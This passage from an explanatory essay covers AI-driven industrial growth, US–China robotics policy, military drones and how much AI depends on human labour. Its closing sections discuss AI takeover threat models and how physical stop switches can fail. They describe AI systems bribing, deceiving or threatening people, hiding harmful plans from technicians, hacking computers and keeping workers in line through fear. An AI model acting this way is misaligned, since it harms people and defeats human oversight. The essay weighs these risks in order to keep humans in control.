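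Oil would run short much sooner, by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. Binder estimates that an economy using solar or nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

Advanced chips may be a more serious limit. Input-output tables show what broad industries buy on average, so they can hide a shortage of one specialised machine, such as the equipment that prints the smallest circuits. When a reader raised chip production in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder doubted that it would limit growth but said he had not investigated it in detail.

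### Slow adoption, regulation and weak demand

Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He notes that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. But people could use chatbots on computers they already owned, whereas factories have to buy and install robots. The world's stock of industrial robots grew 9% in 2025, and at that rate it would take eight years to double.

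Binder also thinks regulation is unlikely to stop the process, because any country that permitted it would become vastly richer. This is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would last, but regulation could still keep growth far below its maximum. Waiting two years for a permit has much the same effect as a two-year construction delay, which made production take twice as long to double in the steel example.

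Another objection is that nobody would buy so much. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* points out that explosive growth would mean people consuming massively more food, energy and housing, while the world's population may eventually shrink. 80,000 Hours replies that wages would rise at first in jobs AI couldn't yet do. It adds that more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000, that this wealth would grow, and that governments already redistribute much of what they tax.

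Binder adds that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a lot of unmet demand, but a tenfold increase takes only 3.3 doublings. After that, rapid growth would depend on new kinds of consumption, or on companies and governments that wanted more factories in order to compete with one another.

### Why many economists expect much slower growth

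Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth if machines replace labour, but they doubt that its assumptions will hold. For explosive growth, automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Firms would need buyers and a reason to invest, AI would have to automate research, and the damage from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay small relative to the gain.

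The two sides differ most clearly in what they assume about automation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that growth can become ten times faster only with full automation, though automating either production or research may be enough. According to Bayesian Investor, Jones instead extrapolates from a century of data in which machines took over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, people would still be doing 74% of today's unautomated tasks in 15 years. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a model fitted to the past 40 years leaves out what we have learned about AI in the last three to five years.

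Some forecasts of slow growth assume that robots will not be good enough. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI will have little effect on productivity in care, construction and hospitality. But robots that could build factories would affect construction.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, while Moll and Imas forecast GDP, which weights each product by how much people spend on it. Suppose factories double their output every year and the rest of the economy grows by 2%. If factory goods account for 20% of spending, GDP grows by about 22%. If they become so cheap that they account for only 3%, GDP grows by about 5%, even though factory output still doubles. Heavy investment in new factories would keep their share of spending higher. Saving matters for the same reason. In a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, described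 in EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), the growth rate depends on how saving responds to automation.

People who expect robots to transform production also disagree about how fast it will happen. 80,000 Hours cites work by Epoch AI in which output grows by 30% a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. NDTV Profit's *AI + Robots Equals To Over 100% Growth In Global Economy* (2026) reports Elon Musk's September prediction that AI and robots would more than double the world economy in under ten years. Doubling in ten years requires only about 7% annual growth.

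Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if Binder's model is right, because under that model, if AGI arrived in 2030, energy production would not double until about 2034.

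## What would capable robots change for national power and for human control over AI?

A country whose factories doubled their output every year would soon outproduce one that grew at today's pace, and it could turn some of that output into weapons. Its robots could also do work that AI systems now depend on people to do. Robots are still far from this, but the American and Chinese governments already treat them as a matter of national security.

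### Software or factories?

One view is that software will decide the contest between the United States and China. The country with the best models and chips would automate research first, then use the results to design better robots, factories and weapons. The other view is that production will decide it, because ideas and model files are easy to copy, while factories, parts suppliers and experienced technicians take years to build up. China could then be behind in AI and still be the first to build millions of useful robots. Davidson and MacAskill ask in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian countries might lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance.

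The United States leads in software. American companies made the top-scoring models in ARC-AGI-3 and in the robot tests described earlier. The US government also restricts China's access to the best chips, and in November 2026 it added limits on Chinese firms' remote use of Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

China leads on most measures of production:

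| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | almost 38,500 | 354,000 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 323 | 193 |
| Share of humanoids shipped, first three quarters of 2026 | at most 3% | 97% |
| Cost of the actuators for one humanoid, 2025 | $58,000 (average outside China) | $22,000 |

The actuator prices come from Morgan Stanley, as reported in UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026), which adds that Tesla uses many Chinese parts in its humanoid. Losing access to those parts would be much worse than paying 2.6 times as much for actuators. The higher price would be a modest handicap, since production in the growth model described earlier still grew fast when robots and chips cost ten times as much.

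China depends on foreign suppliers too. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*, 35–45% of China's high-value robot components come from Japan alone. These are precision parts, such as the gears that let a joint move slowly and accurately. In 2024, though, Chinese robot makers outsold foreign companies in China for the first time, with 57% of the market (Newsgd's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025)).

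The 97% figure overstates the value of China's lead in humanoids, since most of the machines go to entertainment, research and data production. A ministry official said in October that China expected to make more than 100,000 in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). But official counts have been well above those of market researchers, and many of the robots may be unsold. China's planning agency has warned of a bubble.

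Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Chinese and American robot data. China has more robots at work, which could produce more recordings. But the American company Figure collects videos of people, which it can do without first building a large fleet of robots.

### Robotics policy in 2025 and 2026

China's government has created demand for robots. Its five-year plan for 2026–2030 puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). In June 2026, two government bodies began a campaign to get humanoids and similar machines into routine use by the end of the year and to identify more than 100 valuable applications (Gasgoo, *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development*, 2026). Local governments and state-owned companies have to test and deploy the machines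 (Tian, *From dance to factory floor*, 2026). A draft guideline from August proposes at least 100 technical standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

This gives robot makers customers and practical experience sooner than the market would. It may also fill workplaces with robots that nobody would have bought unless ordered to.

American policy has focused on imports. In March 2026, robot makers were still asking the White House for a national strategy. Semafor's *US robot-makers’ push to counter China ‘in a hold’* reports that they feared a repeat of what happened with drones, where the Chinese company DJI took nearly 80% of the American market.

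On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Its notice (FCC, 2026) quotes a finding that foreign governments could use such robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer" them. The rule covers mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines, made in any foreign country, including those an American company builds abroad. Some news reports described it more narrowly, as a ban on Chinese robots.

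New models on the list can't enter the American market unless the Department of War grants an exemption. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that models approved before 28 July can stay on sale, and that certain software updates may continue until at least January 2029. A hostile manufacturer could use updates to take over a robot, but a robot without updates would be easier for others to hack.

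In October, after an investigation that began in September 2025, President Trump declared that imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. The proclamation covers far more equipment than the FCC rule, but it imposed no tariffs and instead orders negotiations with trading partners and a progress report within 180 days. The Commerce Department had found that the United States imports most types of robotics and machinery and doesn't make full use of its factories, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). Tariffs would therefore protect American robot makers but raise the price of machines that other American factories need.

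China announced export controls of its own on 30 November, to take effect on 29 December. Exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that weighs at least 80 kg with its batteries, moves at 20 km/h or more, or can clear an obstacle 30 cm high, among other thresholds (Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies*, 2026). Many smaller humanoids fall below the weight threshold, including Unitree's R1, at under 30 kg (BOL News' *China to restrict exports of large humanoid robots, citing national security*).

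The controls on knowledge are broader, covering four kinds of software and ten kinds of technology for legged robots of any size, including hands, sensors and the control of groups of robots. China's stated reason is that the robots have military uses, but controlling these technologies would also make its industry harder to copy.

### How much is a lead worth?

The value of a lead depends on how fast production grows. If two countries start from the same level and grow at the same rate, but one starts L years earlier, its output will be larger by a factor of

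2^(L/T)

where T is the doubling time in years.

| Doubling time | Lead of one year | Lead of two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years (about the current growth of the world's robot stock) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 |

At today's growth rates, a two-year lead in industrial output would hardly matter, but if output doubled every year, the leading country would produce four times as much as a country two years behind. Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion argues that the leader could therefore quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world.

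But the countries may not start from the same level. If the follower starts with twice as many factories, the leader ends up with only twice its output. Their growth rates may also differ. In the estimates described earlier, an economy that reinvested everything doubled in 1.5 years, while one that gave consumers part of the output took 3 years. If the leader gives consumers part of its output and the follower starts two years later but reinvests everything, the follower catches up two years after it starts. A government that can hold down its people's consumption would have this advantage, which gives some support to the idea that an authoritarian country could start behind and still win.

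A country can also increase its output without improving its technology. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a claim that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. The figure may come from the fact that an economy growing by 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double. But a country that reached twice its rival's output by building more of the same factories would have more weapons, and they wouldn't be 30 years more advanced. To gain that lead, it would have to spend the extra output on research, some of which takes time regardless of funding.

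Several things could shrink a lead or make it less useful, and copying is probably the most important. Rivals can steal model files, hire the leader's engineers and take apart any robot they can buy. If copying cut a two-year lead to six months, the leader's advantage under yearly doubling would fall from a factor of four to about 1.4.

A leading country that exports robots also gives buyers the means of making more of them, but if it refuses to export, it may lose the foreign parts its own factories need. It would then have to build those industries itself before it could double its output. Alliances also matter, because a country with four times the output of each of three rivals has only a third more than all three combined, and because Japan and Germany make parts that both sides want.

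Nuclear weapons also limit how useful an industrial lead is for conquest, because a nuclear-armed country with a quarter of its rival's output can still destroy its rival's cities. If it fired 200 warheads and the defenders stopped 99% of them, two would still get through. A country with a very large lead might eventually overcome this, for example by building huge numbers of interceptors and underwater drones that track submarines. But that would take years, and the period of rapid growth would be dangerous because a government that saw its deterrent disappearing might sabotage or attack the new factories while it still could.

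### Robots in current wars

The armed forces already use many robots, most of them much simpler than humanoids. The White House's August 2026 proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* notes that cheap drones have destroyed far more expensive weapons in recent conflicts.

In Russia's war against Ukraine, pilots have steered most small attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can break the radio link in the last few hundred metres, so on some drones, once the pilot has selected a target, software tracks it and steers the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If so, an army needs one or two drones per hit instead of five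 to ten.

Ground robots in Ukraine have mainly carried supplies, evacuated wounded soldiers and laid or cleared mines. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking near Kharkiv with only ground robots and drones, though people controlled them remotely. The American proclamation on robotics lists similar uses, including reconnaissance, casualty extraction and mine clearance, according to The Hans India's *Trump orders talks on machinery imports*.

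Some weapons can select targets without an operator. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to a person, though it did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone while operating that way. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons doesn't prohibit them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves much room for interpretation.

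A drone that flies into a target needs much less physical skill than a robot that folds towels. Failure also matters less, because an army can send another drone. Military use of such drones is therefore weak evidence that robots will soon do factory work. But it shows that armies may accept autonomy well before it is reliable, because jamming also makes remote control unreliable.

### What AI systems need from people

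Every AI system today depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up new buildings for them. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

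The definition matters for one of the worst outcomes that AI researchers discuss, in which AI systems with goals opposed to ours kill everyone. If they did so before they were self-sufficient, they would soon lose electricity and stop working. This would deter only a system whose goals depend on its continuing to run.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how long AI will depend on humans. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Suppose that 30 million robots could replace them, that factories made 100,000 humanoids in 2026, as China's ministry expects, and that production doubled every year. The total built would pass 30 million in 2034. If each robot lasted only a year, the number in working order would pass 30 million in 2035, only a year later.

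Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, doubts that production would double for so long. He argues that nobody will buy millions of robots that break down after a week, and that for most jobs a simpler machine can do 90% of the work more cheaply while a person does the rest. Six years ago he expected a company's pavement delivery robots to be everywhere soon because they worked well, but they still aren't. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

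Lee also thinks AI might lack knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he suggests, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could relearn the rest by trial and error. Robots' record so far fits Lee's forecast better. Cotra's forecast depends more on whether AI research speeds up. According to the interview summary *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, she expects AI to beat the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Such systems could have people build robots for them, and then replace the remaining human labour within one or two years.

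AI's dependence on people could become weak long before it ended. A system that needed 30 million people could not run unless most of an industrial society kept working, while one that needed 1,000 would have to bribe, deceive or threaten only about one person in eight million. Cotra therefore wants researchers to estimate how many people AI needs and track how that number falls.

### Serious harm without robots

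As Cotra says, it would be a mistake to wait until AI systems are self-sufficient before worrying about control. She finds it plausible that they could take over the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. The July 2026 intrusion showed that AI agents can break into outside computers, and earlier examples showed that people will do physical work for an AI that pays or persuades them. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could kill many people and would not require robots.

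History also gives a reason to doubt that people would keep control of an AI system just because it depended on their work. Dictators have depended on millions of workers, including those who ran the power stations, but each worker was afraid to stop alone. An AI system that controlled communications, money and a police force might keep people working in the same way.

People who do physical work can limit what an AI system does, and they would lose that ability if robots replaced them. For example, technicians can switch off a data centre, and a system planning something harmful has to hide it from them. Forethought argues that a faster industrial explosion could bring an AI takeover sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure. Networked robots would also let someone who breaks into a computer system act physically, for example by controlling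 the humanoids in a warehouse.

New Chinese ethics guidelines ask developers to build robots that people can suspend, adjust or stop (Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026)). If an AI system took over a robot's software, a stop command that runs through that software would fail. A switch that physically cuts the power would be safer, if a person could reach it.

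### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

People could also lose control to other people. Governments now depend on citizens to produce wealth, pay taxes and fight. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but elite troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A ruler with an obedient robot army and automated factories would not have faced that problem.

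In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this danger the "intelligence curse" and compared it to the situation in some oil states. A government that gets its income from oil has less need of educated and healthy taxpayers, and often spends less on them. With robots, a government would not need its citizens as soldiers either.

Norway, the usual counterexample, found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with generous public services because its parliament, courts and voters already controlled the government. Pensioners in many countries also do well without working or fighting, because they vote. These cases suggest that citizens can keep their power if strong institutions exist before the robots do. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who would object if anyone cancelled elections, so they are only partial evidence about a country that needs nobody to work or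 fight.

Being needed has often given people little protection. Slave owners needed slaves, and Stalin needed workers and soldiers. But those people had few safe ways to withhold their labour, and rulers tended to make concessions where people could withhold it safely.

Replacement would also have to be nearly complete. If Lee is right about the last 1% of physical work, the technicians who repair the robots could still halt an army. But a ruler can buy the loyalty of a few thousand technicians much more easily than that of a whole population.

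How much power a ruler would gain also depends on who can command the robots. A country could require several independent officials to approve any order to use force at home, and have its military robots check for that approval. Whoever controlled the software could remove the check, so inspectors independent of the ruler would need access to the code and the machines running it.
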